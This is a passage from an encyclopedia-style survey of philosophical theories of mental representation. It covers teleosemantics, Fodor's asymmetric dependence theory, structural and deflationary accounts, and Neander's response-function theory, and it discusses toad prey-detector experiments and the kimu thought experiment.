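Artiga argues that this idea covers too many representations. In Millikan's theory, every representation has a consumer whose function is to produce some effect. If a representation directs whatever effect it is supposed to lead to, then every representation is directive, including an ordinary belief. Millikan replied that the argument rests on misunderstandings of her position. Her 1995 account suggests an answer to it. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone stay dry, but it can also help her work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. The belief has no single result that it is supposed to bring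 about, so it has no directive content. On this reading, however, a belief differs from a hen's call in how varied its uses are, which looks like a matter of degree.

### Papineau's version

David Papineau, who also published a teleological theory in 1984, starts with desires. A desire represents the effect that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief represents the condition that would guarantee that actions based on it satisfy the desires behind them. For example, someone who wants food looks in the fridge because of a belief B. Looking there will satisfy her desire if there is food in the fridge, so B represents that there is food in the fridge.

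The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several difficulties for Papineau's theory. Desires can be as new as beliefs, like John's desire to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree. Other desires, like the desire for sunny weather, cannot help to bring about what they are for. Papineau could say that basic desires and beliefs give content to concepts, which people then combine in new ways, but he would have to spell this out. Another difficulty is that an action such as looking in the fridge depends on many beliefs at once, including one about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore assigns conditions to whole sets of beliefs and finds the content of a single belief by comparing the sets that contain it. Even if all these beliefs were true, the action could fail, because its success also depends on things about which the person may have no beliefs, such as the strength of gravity.

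In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau gives a more general scheme that also covers animals without desires. Suppose a consumer has the job of achieving an end E, and it responds to a signal R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B leads to E. The end is the consumer's own specific job, not the further benefits that normally follow. Thirst, for example, has done its job once the person has drunk, even if her stomach is too ill to absorb the water.

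This scheme ties truth closely to usefulness, and critics object that falsehoods can be useful too. Papineau considers the suggestion that most people overrate their social standing and this keeps them enterprising. He replies that such a belief may have two functions. It may raise morale even when false, but it also has the function of guiding action, which requires it to be true. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money because she overrates her popularity will probably not win it.

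### Too much content, or too little

Bees that follow a dance to nectar also need oxygen and gravity. These conditions help to explain the success of ancestral bees, so we might ask why the dance does not represent them too. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has replied that a signal represents only conditions specific to it, and oxygen is present whether or not a bee dances. Millikan appeals instead to the mapping rule. The dance does not change with the amount of oxygen in the air, and the workers could not use such a change if there were one.

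These replies may not always give the same result. Bees tend to stay in the hive when it rains, so a dance is a sign of weather fit for flying, which the workers also need. Shea's reply may therefore imply that the dance's content includes the weather. Millikan can more easily exclude it, because bees did not evolve to dance in order to inform each other about the weather.

Neander and others similarly object that the theory makes contents too specific. Workers gain nothing if the nectar is poisonous or if a bird catches them on the way, so one might conclude that the second dance represents *nectar 200 metres west that is not poisonous, with no hungry birds on the route*. Millikan answers that the producer must have had some way of varying its signals with the condition they represent. A forager cannot check the whole route for birds, and her dance would be the same if there were one. Withrington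 proposes a related restriction, that whatever an animal signal represents must be among the causes of the signalling.

These answers give the producer a larger role than many readers had found in the theory. Millikan says the requirement was already there in 1984, but that she left it in the background in "Biosemantics", her best-known paper. However, the more content depends on what a producer can detect, the less clear it is why a state should represent something useful, such as food, and not the look or smell by which the animal detects it. Neander argues that the state represents the look or smell, and much of that debate is about a frog and an imaginary creature called the kimu.

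The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has the opposite worry, that the theory gives beliefs too little content. Suppose someone believes that all stars are hot. Some stars are so far away that nothing about them can ever affect her. The belief would serve her just as well if it were true only of the other stars, so perhaps it represents only those. Millikan replies that the mapping rule comes from the past successes of a whole class of beliefs, not from the usefulness of this one. Most beliefs about "all" of something concern small groups in which every member matters, as when a baker believes that all the cookies are gone. If such cases established the rule, it can also apply to stars that nobody will ever see. The reply depends on Millikan's simplifying assumption that people have a specialised mechanism for general beliefs.

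### Whether "use" presupposes representation

In 2026 Yiling Wu argued in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics cannot explain how representations first arose. Wu accepts that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but argues that the theory's appeal to a consumer does. The theory applies to a state only if some further mechanism, the consumer, already uses that state in an organised way. Wu takes this to mean using the state as a guide to something, which would already make it a representation. Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appeal to genetic replication.

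Papineau had already addressed a version of this worry by taking interpretation to be a matter of acting. A monkey interprets an alarm call as a sign of an eagle if it responds in a way that suits eagles, such as by looking up. If interpreting the call instead meant having a further thought about it, the theory would be circular, because that thought would need its own content. Artiga also notes that we can define an interpreter causally and functionally, as a system that takes the signal as input and has the function of producing some activity in response.

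A first representation can be described in these terms. Suppose a mutation in some early sea animal connects a light-sensitive cell to a muscle, so that the animal jerks away when a shadow falls on it. Nothing yet has the function of responding to predators. But some shadows come from predators, so animals with the connection survive more often and leave more offspring. After many generations, the connection exists because past jerks took animals away from predators. By Millikan's definition, the signal from the cell to the muscle now represents a predator. The muscle "used" the signal from the start, but only in the sense that the signal made it contract.

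Wu would answer that this only describes a physical state and its causes and effects, and does not explain why the state counts as a representation. Millikan and Wu seem to disagree about what there is to explain. In 2020 Millikan restated the theory as the claim that "representation" is a function term, meaning that we call something a representation if it has a certain kind of function and performs it in a certain kind of way. On this view, neuroscientists do not need a special sense of the word. She was even willing to say that the arms of a Watt governor, which rise and fall to regulate a steam engine, represent the state of the engine. If she is right, once we know that the signal in the sea animal has the relevant function and how it performs it, there is no further fact about whether it represents.

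Wu has a more demanding notion, on which a representation must be able to fail in a way that the system's own organisation can detect, not just an observer. The sea animal probably does not meet this standard, because nothing in it registers a mistake when it jerks away from a harmless shadow and swims on. But many of the states that teleosemantics is meant to explain would not meet it either. Someone who insists on this standard is objecting that Millikan's definition is too broad, which is different from objecting that it is circular.

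## Representation without natural purposes, 1987 to 2022

Teleosemantics needs a process such as natural selection or learning to give inner states their functions. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who named the disjunction problem, doubted that either process could do this. Selection might enlarge the brain or dedicate a region to faces, but if it shaped individual representations, people would presumably be born with ideas of cars and movie stars. Learning avoids this problem but raises another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also traces to Fodor. Suppose a teacher trains Joan to have a state, R, when she sees a cat. The day after her training ends, a small fox triggers R. It would have done so the day before too, so perhaps she has learned to represent *cat or small fox*. The teacher meant her to learn *cat*, but a theory that explains content cannot rely on what the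 teacher meant.

Fodor and several later philosophers tried to keep representation while giving natural purposes a smaller role or none. We can compare their accounts by asking whether each one allows a state to be wrong, whether it makes the state's content depend on an observer, and whether it implies that nearly everything represents something.

### Why foxes cause thoughts of cats

Fodor published his alternative, the asymmetric dependence theory, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Cats and small foxes both cause R in Joan, but foxes do so only because they look like cats and cats cause R. If cats stopped causing R, foxes would stop too. But if foxes stopped causing R, perhaps because Joan had learned to look at their tails, cats would still cause it. Because the dependence is asymmetric, R means *cat*, and Joan is mistaken when a fox causes it.

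More exactly, R means *cat* if:

1. it is a law that cats cause R;
2. anything else that causes R does so only because cats do, and cats do not cause R because of it; and
3. this dependence holds at each moment, so that breaking the link between cats and R would immediately break the other links.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food made it salivate first, but salivation is not a thought about food. The bell's effect depends on food's past effect, since the bell would go on working for a while if food suddenly stopped making the dog salivate.

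On this theory a state can be wrong, and its content depends on causal laws, not on what anyone believes about them. A state with only one possible cause meets the three conditions too easily, because there is no second causal link that could depend on the first. For example, if only fire could produce smoke, smoke would mean fire. In 1990 Fodor therefore added that things other than what the state represents must sometimes actually cause it.

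However, the conditions may hardly ever hold. Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a well-placed electrode could probably produce almost any brain state. If an electrode can cause R in Joan, its ability to do so does not depend on the ability of cats to cause R, so R fails the second condition and does not mean *cat*.

The theory also has trouble with distal content. Suppose, unrealistically, that cats cause R through a single pattern of light on Joan's retina. If cats changed their appearance, they would stop causing R, but the pattern would still cause it. If the pattern stopped causing R, cats would stop too. The link with cats therefore depends on the link with the pattern, so the theory implies that R means the pattern rather than cats. In reality there are many such patterns, as well as sounds and smells. Breaking the link between R and any one of them leaves the others intact,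 so there may be no single link on which all the rest depend, in which case R would have no content.

Critics have also asked why foxes can cause R only because cats can. The natural answer is that Joan mistakes the fox for a cat, but this assumes that R already means *cat*. Fodor could avoid this circularity by replying that the dependence only has to exist, whatever produces it. That would still leave unexplained why brains contain such a convenient pattern of dependence. A history of learning about cats might explain it, but this would bring back the kind of process Fodor wanted to do without.

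### Maps, keys and toy cars

A map represents a city partly by sharing its structure. If one dot is above another on the map, the place it stands for is north of the other place. In general, a mapping m from the parts of a representation to the things they stand for preserves structure if, whenever parts a and b stand in relation P, m(a) and m(b) stand in a corresponding relation Q. Structural theories hold that inner states represent in this way. These theories explain well why representations are useful. Someone who has never walked from the station to the museum can work out the way from a map, and a rat with a map in its head might find a shortcut by a similar process.

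Structural theories also seem well placed to meet the philosopher William Ramsey's job description challenge (2007), which is to say what a state does that makes it a representation. As Bernache (2021) puts it in *The explanatory function of the notion of internal representation*, a state meets this demand only if we have to describe it as a representation to understand the process it takes part in. The current in a doorbell wire correlates with visitors and makes the bell ring, but we can explain the ringing without saying the current represents a visitor. Ramsey called such a state a mere causal relay, and he thought the inner states of neural networks were relays too.

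One of Ramsey's own examples of a state that passes the test is a groove in a toy car, which Egan describes in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. A rudder runs along the groove and turns the wheels, steering the car through an S-shaped tunnel. The groove has the same shape as the tunnel, and Ramsey counts it as a representation of the tunnel. Critics object that the car cannot get through any other tunnel, and François Tonneau argued in 2011 that by the same standard a key represents a lock.

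Things can easily share structure. Suppose three neurons fire at 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second. Their order matches the order of three rooms along a corridor, but it also matches three sisters in order of age, or the same rooms in reverse. Larger structures have fewer accidental matches, but still many. Similarity also goes both ways. A city is as similar to its map as the map is to the city, but the city does not represent the map. Nor does similarity determine which of two identical twins a photograph represents. Stampe noted that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her twin Trudy, and that it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera.

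Error is a problem for the same reason. If a map represents whatever shares its structure, then a map of London with a bridge in the wrong place is an accurate map of some other place with that layout, if one exists, rather than a bad map of London. To count the misplaced bridge as a mistake, we need an independent reason to say that the map is supposed to be of London.

Structural theorists have suggested several reasons why a structure might represent one thing rather than another. Alistair Isaac requires the object to have caused the structure, while Ramsey appeals to how the system uses the structure. Cummins, who defended a structural theory in 1996, accepted that a structure has many contents but used a teleological theory to determine its target. A purely structural theory needs no observer, but it makes almost everything a representation and leaves little room for error. Cummins's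 version handles error better because it relies on purposes.

### Egan on mathematics and the intentional gloss

Frances Egan draws a different conclusion from the failure to find a natural relation that fixes content. She thinks that cognitive science does not need one. Her main example is a theory of early vision that David Marr published in 1982. It describes a filter that takes in the light intensity I at each point of the retinal image and computes

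∇²(G ∗ I),

where G blurs the image slightly and ∇² measures how quickly the slope of the intensity is changing. For a single row of points without blurring, we can approximate ∇² at each point by adding its two neighbours and subtracting twice its own value. If the intensities are 10, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 50, the results for the four middle points are +10, +10, −10 and −10. The sign changes between 20 and 40, which is where the light increases fastest. Such changes of sign often occur at the boundary of an object, so finding them helps an animal to see.

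For Egan, the filter's states have a mathematical content, the numbers that go into and come out of this function, and this content is essential to the theory. The same filter would compute the same function in an ear, or on a planet where light behaved differently. Similarly, the brain may plan a reach by subtracting the hand's position from the target's, and a sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course.

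Scientists also say that a state in the visual system represents an edge. Egan calls this its cognitive content and regards it as an "intentional gloss", which helps people understand how the mathematics explains vision. In her thought experiment, a mechanism called Visua responds to edges on Earth, while an identical mechanism on Twin Earth responds to shadows. Each helps its owner see. A textbook for both planets could say the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. No natural fact makes this description worse, but readers on Earth would find it less helpful.

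The gloss is not arbitrary. A state could represent a share price only if it varied with the price and the system used it in a suitable way. But several descriptions usually meet these requirements, and the theorist chooses among them by asking which capacity needs explaining and which description is easiest to follow.

On this account, cognitive content can be wrong only relative to a task. In poor light, a shadow may put a visual filter into a state that theorists describe as representing an edge. The filter has still computed its usual function. The result counts as an error only because the theorist is explaining how the animal sees objects, and here the computation does not help the animal see them.

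Egan rejects part of Ramsey's demand. She denies that content explains what a state does, because the state's physical properties and the computation already explain that. If representation seems to disappear from the finished theory, she thinks this is no worse than the disappearance of a special life force from biology. A scientific model of a neural network can still posit representations, as long as it identifies patterns of activation that help to produce a cognitive capacity and assigns contents to them. Her account does not imply that everything represents, because it covers only explanations of cognition and implies nothing about steam engines or Venus flytraps. For the same reason, it does not tell us where representation stops in general.

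### Tracking, relative to an explanation

Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, gives explanations a similar role but makes content part of the explanation itself. Hacohen holds that representing something is having the function of tracking it, in Cummins's causal-role sense of "function". A neural state x represents X, relative to an explanation A of some capacity, if x can track X and A correctly explains the capacity partly by citing x's ability to do so.

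For example, people can keep their eyes on an object while turning their heads. Nerve fibres from the inner ear fire at a rate that varies with head velocity, and the brain uses this signal to turn the eyes the other way. The standard explanation of this reflex relies on the fibres tracking head velocity, so relative to that explanation they represent head velocity.

Hacohen argues, following a suggestion by Godfrey-Smith, that components with causal-role functions can malfunction, although such functions had seemed to leave no room for it. The function belongs to a type of component, and a particular component malfunctions if it cannot do what components of its type do according to the explanation. Someone's fibres therefore misrepresent head velocity if they do not track it. Garson objected that this makes malfunction a matter of what people want, and that his hands are not dysfunctional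 just because he would like them to have retractable metal claws. Hacohen replies that they would be dysfunctional only if a correct explanation of some human capacity cited the ability of hands to produce claws.

The explanation also has to determine which of the possible contents the fibres have. When the head turns, fluid in the inner ear lags behind and pushes on a small flap, which bends the hair cells that drive the fibres. The fibres therefore track the movement of both the fluid and the head, and the reflex depends on both. Hacohen says the fibres represent head velocity because that is what the explanation cites.

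This makes error depend on the choice of explanation too. When someone stops spinning on an office chair, the fluid keeps moving for a while, so the fibres signal that her head is turning when it is still. The fibres are wrong relative to an explanation of the reflex that cites head velocity, but right relative to one that cites the fluid, as a physiologist's might. Dretske's example of the bacteria raised the same difficulty. Hacohen accepts that a state can have different contents in different explanations, and notes that neuroscientists already describe some cells in the visual cortex as carrying information about both orientation and contrast. But the person on the chair sees the room spin, and it is odd to say that her visual system is mistaken only under one description of her ear.

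Neander objected more generally that we cannot explain thoughts by functions that depend on researchers' aims, because having an aim involves having thoughts. Hacohen agrees but says that the account concerns only what neuroscientists mean by "representation", and that they may not be talking about the states that will one day explain thought. This reply is fair, but it does not solve the philosophical puzzle about thought.

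The approach excludes tree rings because no capacity of the tree depends on the rings tracking its age. If the approach didn't require the state to be neural, it would include the arms of a Watt governor, because their angle tracks the engine's speed and this explains how the governor keeps that speed steady.

### Burge on accuracy and survival

The American philosopher Tyler Burge wanted content to be independent of observers, but he did not think anyone could explain it in simpler terms. In his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, he argued that representation is a basic natural kind whose members have conditions under which they are accurate. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he held that representation first appears in perception, and that states which merely register a stimulus do not have it. So representations can be wrong, and only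 some creatures have them. But Burge does not reduce what makes a state accurate or inaccurate to causes or functions.

His main argument against teleosemantics is that there is a "root mismatch" between biological success and representational success. Biological functions concern the practical matters of survival and reproduction, whereas accuracy is a relation between a state and the world and does not in itself benefit an animal. As he put it, "Evolution does not care about veridicality." He argued that an animal's predator detector has the function of starting an escape, not of detecting predators as such.

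Burge imagined a rabbit-like animal whose alarm usually goes off when there is no predator. The animal runs each time, and the exercise keeps it fit enough to escape when a predator does come. A false alarm is inaccurate, but it helps the animal, so Burge saw no sense in which the alarm had failed biologically.

Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, replies that a function need not be good in itself. A polar bear's white fur matches the snow, which helps the bear get close to its prey. Matching the snow is therefore a function of the fur, even though it does not itself feed the bear. Perception can likewise help an animal by matching its surroundings. If only effects that are good in themselves counted as functions, pumping blood would not be a function of the heart.

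Graham also points out that a trait can have several functions. The alarm may serve both to promote the animal's fitness and to detect predators, and a false alarm does the first but fails at the second. Accuracy matters in Burge's example, since an alarm that put the predator in the wrong place could send the animal toward it.

This seems right, but it does not fully establish teleosemantics. A state can have the function of being accurate only if it has content. Graham's argument shows that evolution can favour accuracy, but teleosemanticists also have to show that functions explain content.

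Millikan's theory determines a representation's content by what explained its past successes, so a false alarm can still do an animal some good. In Burge's example, the presence of a predator helps explain why running saved the lives of the animal's ancestors, but not why running made them physically fit. A teleosemanticist can use the escapes to determine the alarm's content, provided that they helped the alarm persist. If exercise had been the only benefit, the theory would give no reason to think that the alarm represented predators.

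Other defenders of teleosemantics have rejected Burge's arguments. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, considers three of them and finds none convincing. *A Teleosemantic Response to Burge's Attack on Semantic Reductionism* (2024) argues that his arguments give no reason to stop trying to explain representation in more basic terms.

### Purposes for computations

In *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, Coelho Mollo thinks Burge's objection works at most against an overly simple teleosemantics, but sees a wider dilemma. It is hard for theories that use functions to fix content to settle which of several possible contents a representation has, while theories that leave functions out tend to imply that representations are everywhere. Coelho Mollo suggests using functions to say what a system computes, and then explaining representation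 partly in terms of computation.

On this view, a physical system computes if it has the function of turning inputs into outputs according to a rule. The function can come from natural selection or from a designer. Without this requirement, almost everything would count as computing, since almost everything changes from one state to another in a regular way. The requirement also explains how a system can miscompute. A circuit that has the function of computing f miscomputes if it overheats and computes g instead. Egan allows for such errors in mathematical content, and the circuit's function is a reason to say that it is computing f badly rather than g well.

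Functions may be too coarse to determine content, but Coelho Mollo argues that they are precise enough to determine computations. Suppose a circuit has two inputs and produces a high voltage only when both are high. The circuit computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, but "or" if those values are swapped. Natural selection could not favour one over the other, because the circuit is physically the same in both cases. But on this account the computation is just the pattern of voltages, so identifying it does not require choosing between "and" and "or".

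This narrows down what can represent. Blood vessels keep the brain working, much as a fan keeps a computer working, but as far as we know they do not take part in its computations, so they are not candidates. It also helps with a problem the philosopher Rosa Cao raised in 2012. A neuron deep in the brain receives signals from other neurons and sends signals to others. If we fix its content by its own direct contribution, it may represent only that the previous neuron is active, which adds nothing to a causal description. But it can still have the function of carrying out one step in a long computation from the senses to the muscles.

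The account also distinguishes miscomputation from misrepresentation. When someone first puts on prism glasses, her visual system may compute everything correctly and still misrepresent where things are, because the glasses have changed how its inputs relate to the world. But this is misrepresentation only if the system's states represent locations, and the computation does not determine whether they do. As Egan noted, the same function could serve vision or hearing. Coelho Mollo accepts that computation only limits the possible contents, and leaves open whether biological functions, shared structure or something else should determine which of the remaining contents a state has.

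## Purpose fixed by what a system responds to: Neander's theory, 1991 to 2017

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are insects. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that sets off the snap represents food, because snapping helped past frogs only when there was food in front of them. Neander argued instead that a sensory state represents what the sensory system is supposed to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect whether something is nourishing, so on her view the state represents something small, dark and moving.

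Neander built this theory on the definition of function she published in 1991, and gave its fullest version in her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*. The theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. Mendelovici and Bourget write in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* that she assumed most other mental content derives from these states, and perhaps from a few core concepts.

### Functions to respond

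Millikan and Papineau thought that a theory of this kind wrongly starts from a state's causes instead of its effects. A function is something an item does, such as pumping blood. The cause of a frog's inner state is not something the state does, so it seems that the cause cannot be part of the state's function. Shea added that natural selection acts only on effects, regardless of how they come about.

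Neander replied in a chapter of *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013). The pineal gland secretes melatonin, which makes people sleepy. Some glands might secrete it when the light dims, others when the light brightens, and others more or less at random. People see poorly at night, so the first kind would probably help them most, and selection could favour it because of what triggers the secretion. The gland would then have the function of secreting melatonin *in response to dimming light*. Similarly, the pancreas has the function of secreting insulin in response to high blood sugar. Neander called these response functions. "Response" is a purely causal term here, so a gland can respond to the light without representing it.

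Shea's point holds for two glands that have the same results, since selection could not favour one over the other. But a gland that worked at random would not have the same results, because it would often make people sleepy at noon. Neander's reply therefore seems right. Every function involves an effect, but selection can favour a mechanism because it produces that effect at the right time.

A visual system can have response functions too. Suppose selection favoured it partly because red things put it into a certain state, called RED. Then RED represents red, and it misrepresents if a contrast illusion produces it when nothing red is there. Neander's theory keeps Dretske's idea that representations are supposed to carry information, but drops his requirement of certainty. For Neander, a state carries information about what caused it, even if something else could have caused it.

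### Why the content is not the light

An insect affects a frog's brain only through the light it reflects, so the frog's visual system must also have the function of responding to that light. Neander needed a reason why the content is not the light, and her analysis has a second clause for this purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a state R of a sensory system S represents C, and not some nearer cause P, if:

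1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's visual system responds to certain patterns of light as a means of responding to small, dark, moving objects, not the other way around, so the content concerns the objects. Unlike the solution Dretske proposed in 1986, this one doesn't require the frog to learn anything, so it also covers inborn states.

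The second clause only narrows down the things to which the system responds, so it does not change the content from small, dark, moving things to food, even though responding to such things was a means of getting food. Nutritional value has never made a difference to what a frog's visual system does, so it already fails the first clause.

Carolyn Price and Artiga have questioned whether the second clause is consistent with Neander's basic idea. The light alone satisfies that idea, since the system has the function of responding to it. Schulte defends the theory's consistency but argues that it gives some states the wrong content, perhaps including those involved in smell. He has proposed a modified version.

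### Ewert's toads

Neander devoted a chapter of her book to toads because neuroscientists know a good deal about how toads recognise prey. Much of this knowledge comes from the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, who began studying the question in the early 1960s.

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared the behaviour of toads with the activity of their nerve cells. In the behavioural experiments, a small black shape moved across a white background at 20 degrees per second, seven centimetres from a toad's eyes. The shape was at first a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres, which the experimenters then made two, four, eight and ten times as long in one of two directions. A shape lengthened along its direction of travel moved like a crawling worm, while one lengthened at right angles to its travel moved like a worm standing upright and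 sliding sideways. They called the second kind of shape an "antiworm".

A toad turns towards something that it is about to catch, so the experimenters counted turns per minute, using 20 toads. Toads preferred the worm-like stripes, and they turned less and less often as an antiworm grew longer. For stripes of a given size, the researchers measured this preference as

D = (W − A) / (W + A),

where W is the response to the worm and A is the response to the antiworm. For example, 30 turns towards the worm and 10 towards the antiworm would give D = 20/40 = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that toads responded only to the worm. The two stripes in each comparison had the same size, colour and nutritional value, which was zero. They differed only in how their shape was related to their movement.

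The researchers also recorded from 89 cells in paralysed toads while similar stripes crossed their field of view. They correlated the response of each class of cell with toads' turning, separately for worms and antiworms. A correlation of 1 would mean that the cells' activity rose and fell with length in the same pattern as turning did.

| Cells | Location | Number | Correlation for worms | Correlation for antiworms |
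|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | thalamus and pretectum | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5.1 | optic tectum | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5.2 | optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six classes of cell matched the toads' behaviour well for worms, but T5.2 cells gave the best match for antiworms. T5.2 cells are in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. Each correlation rests on only five lengths of stripe, so the small difference between R2 and T5.2 may not mean much, but the difference between T5.2 and TH3 is large. No class of cell responded only to worm-like shapes, but T5.2 cells responded more strongly to them, as the toads did.

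In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier (2018) describes the circuit behind this preference. T5.1 cells, which are sensitive to worm-like shapes, excite T5.2 cells, while TH3 cells, which are sensitive to antiworms, inhibit them. A worm therefore excites the T5.2 cells strongly and causes little inhibition. When the same stripe moves as an antiworm, the inhibition largely suppresses their response.

Later experiments on freely moving toads suggest that T5.2 cells help control prey-catching. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that a T5.2 cell fired faster and faster at a worm-like stripe, and that the toad began to turn shortly after the firing rate peaked. An antiworm produced only one or two spikes, and the toad stayed still. After the experimenters destroyed part of the pretectal thalamus, which removed the inhibition,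 neither the cell nor the toad distinguished worms from antiworms. The toad treated any moving object as prey and stopped fleeing from threats. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells also made toads try to catch prey when there was none.

Another of these experiments bears on the problem of distal content. Ewert's group moved squares of different sizes around a toad at different distances. A small square nearby can cast as large an image on the retina as a bigger square further away. Cells in the retina responded to the size of the image, whereas cells in the tectum responded to the actual size of the square. The tectal cells therefore track the object more closely than its image. Neander's second clause is still needed, because the toad must get its information about distance from the light too. The tectal cells probably also respond to some more complicated pattern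 of light, spread over space and time.

### Two kinds of indeterminacy

Even if the content concerns the object and not the light, an object has many properties. In 1990 Fodor asked us to suppose that, in a frog's environment, all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have helped frogs just as much as snapping at flies, so we can describe the detector's function as detecting either one. But if its content depends on which description we choose, the theory has not shown that nature fixes the content.

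A second problem, which the magnetic bacteria also raised, remains even if these properties do not always occur together. Selection can favour a trait for a chain of effects. In Neander's 1995 example, a population of antelope had a new form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them live on higher ground, which gave them better pasture and improved their health. Similarly, a frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog to catch them. Eating them then helped it to survive. The prey's visible features and its nutritional value are both part of this chain.

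Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, classifies such problems differently. Dragonflies have neurons that fire when a small target moves in a certain direction, and these help them catch prey in up to 95% of attempts. Artiga calls the problem of distal content horizontal indeterminacy, as when we cannot tell whether the neurons represent a mosquito or the light it casts on the dragonfly's eye. Vertical indeterminacy is about which property of the mosquito they represent, such as being black, small or nutritious. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory solves the horizontal problem but not the vertical one, because the success of past dragonflies depended on the prey being both small enough to catch and nutritious.

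Neander's theory has a simple answer to the vertical problem. Selection cannot have favoured a frog's visual system for responding to nutritional value, or to membership of the biological order of flies, if the system could never respond to these properties, even if they always occurred together with small, dark, moving things. The experiments on toads support this reasoning, since T5.2 cells fire at an inedible black stripe moving lengthwise and almost stop firing when the same stripe moves at right angles to its length.

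### Which snaps are mistakes

Other philosophers have given the frog's state different contents. Nicholas Agar combined the candidates into *small, dark, moving frog food*. Martínez suggested in 2013 that the state represents the natural kind that explains why these properties usually occur together, so its content is something like *there is a fly*. Artiga also favours this content, and combined Martínez's approach with Millikan's. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the state has no single determinate content, but that this indeterminacy is fairly harmless, like the vagueness of a word.

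These proposals differ on when a frog is making a mistake. A healthy frog may snap at a fly, a small dark beetle that is edible, or a moving pellet. A frog with damage to its thalamus may also snap at an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

| Content of the frog's state | Fly | Small, dark beetle | Dark pellet | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (Millikan) | correct | correct | mistake | mistake |
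| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | correct | correct | correct | mistake |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | correct | correct | mistake | mistake |
| A fly (Martínez, Artiga) | correct | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| No determinate content (Bergman) | correct | unsettled | unsettled | mistake |

The last row assumes that a snap is clearly correct or clearly a mistake only if all the candidate contents give the same result. Bergman thinks that this indeterminacy would explain why philosophers still disagree about the frog, and that there are good reasons to believe it does not extend to human beliefs. Artiga is less willing to accept it, because it might also affect many unconscious states in the human brain to which cognitive scientists give definite contents. He also rejects Agar's solution, because a theory has to give each state a plausible content as well as a definite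 one. As Neander once pointed out, a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would also avoid indeterminacy.

The damaged frogs show that a frog can be wrong about what it sees even if the content is not food or flies. Some early participants in the debate assumed that it couldn't, and so that the content had to be food or flies. But on Neander's theory, a healthy frog that swallows a pellet has seen correctly and been unlucky, which many people find odd.

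She accepted this result mainly because it fits the science of vision. Vision scientists want to explain how the brain gets from a pattern of light on the retina to a state that can guide action, and they usually assume that the brain represents an object's visible features before anything deeper. Collier gives the example of a red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, which is distasteful to toads but still makes their T5.2 cells fire. We can explain why the cells fire by saying that they respond to worm-like shapes, but not by saying that they respond to prey.

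Ewert calls T5.2 cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors" because they prefer worm-like shapes but do not respond only to them, and because their activity shows how likely an object is to belong to the category of prey. He defines this category by what toads try to catch, which can include a black stripe. The name therefore does not imply that the cells represent food, although it may seem to support Millikan.

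Collier objects that a content should also explain behaviour. Catching something is appropriate only if it is prey, so to explain why a toad does it, we should say that the toad represents prey. Collier concludes that the T5.2 cells have two contents, because they have the function of varying with worm-like shapes and also with the presence of prey. The content about shape explains how the toad's visual system works, and the content about prey explains what the toad does.

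Neander could reply that a toad tries to catch worm-like things because its brain represents them as worm-like, and that this was useful because most of them were prey. The fact that most were prey is part of the toad's evolutionary history, but it does not have to be part of what the toad represents. This explanation seems complete for an animal that reacts the same way whether or not the thing is edible.

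### The kimu

Paul Pietroski (1992) makes a similar point about Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu could not see colours until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Their climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley below at dawn. This is the only reason selection favours the mutation.

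On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf, because that is what explains the success of past kimu. Pietroski found this hard to believe. A kimu today might never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one if it did. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Neander's theory implies that B represents red, since the mechanism was sensitive to red and not to snorf.

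Millikan accepted that B means something like *fewer snorf this way*. She argued for distinguishing the properties that a state represents from those that cause it. Nutritional value is invisible, so if a perception could represent only what causes it, a tortoise could never see that there was food ahead. Price also defends Millikan's interpretation, arguing that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red.

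Both sides expect the kimu to walk towards the red flag and disagree only about whether B is then false, so the flag does not settle the dispute. But Price's argument seems weak, because wanting to see something red is reason enough to climb a hill if one enjoys seeing red. A kimu that has never met a snorf would behave the same way whether or not snorf had ever existed. The snorf explain why there are kimu that climb hills, but it is hard to see how they help explain why this kimu is climbing now.

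### Contents that are not causes

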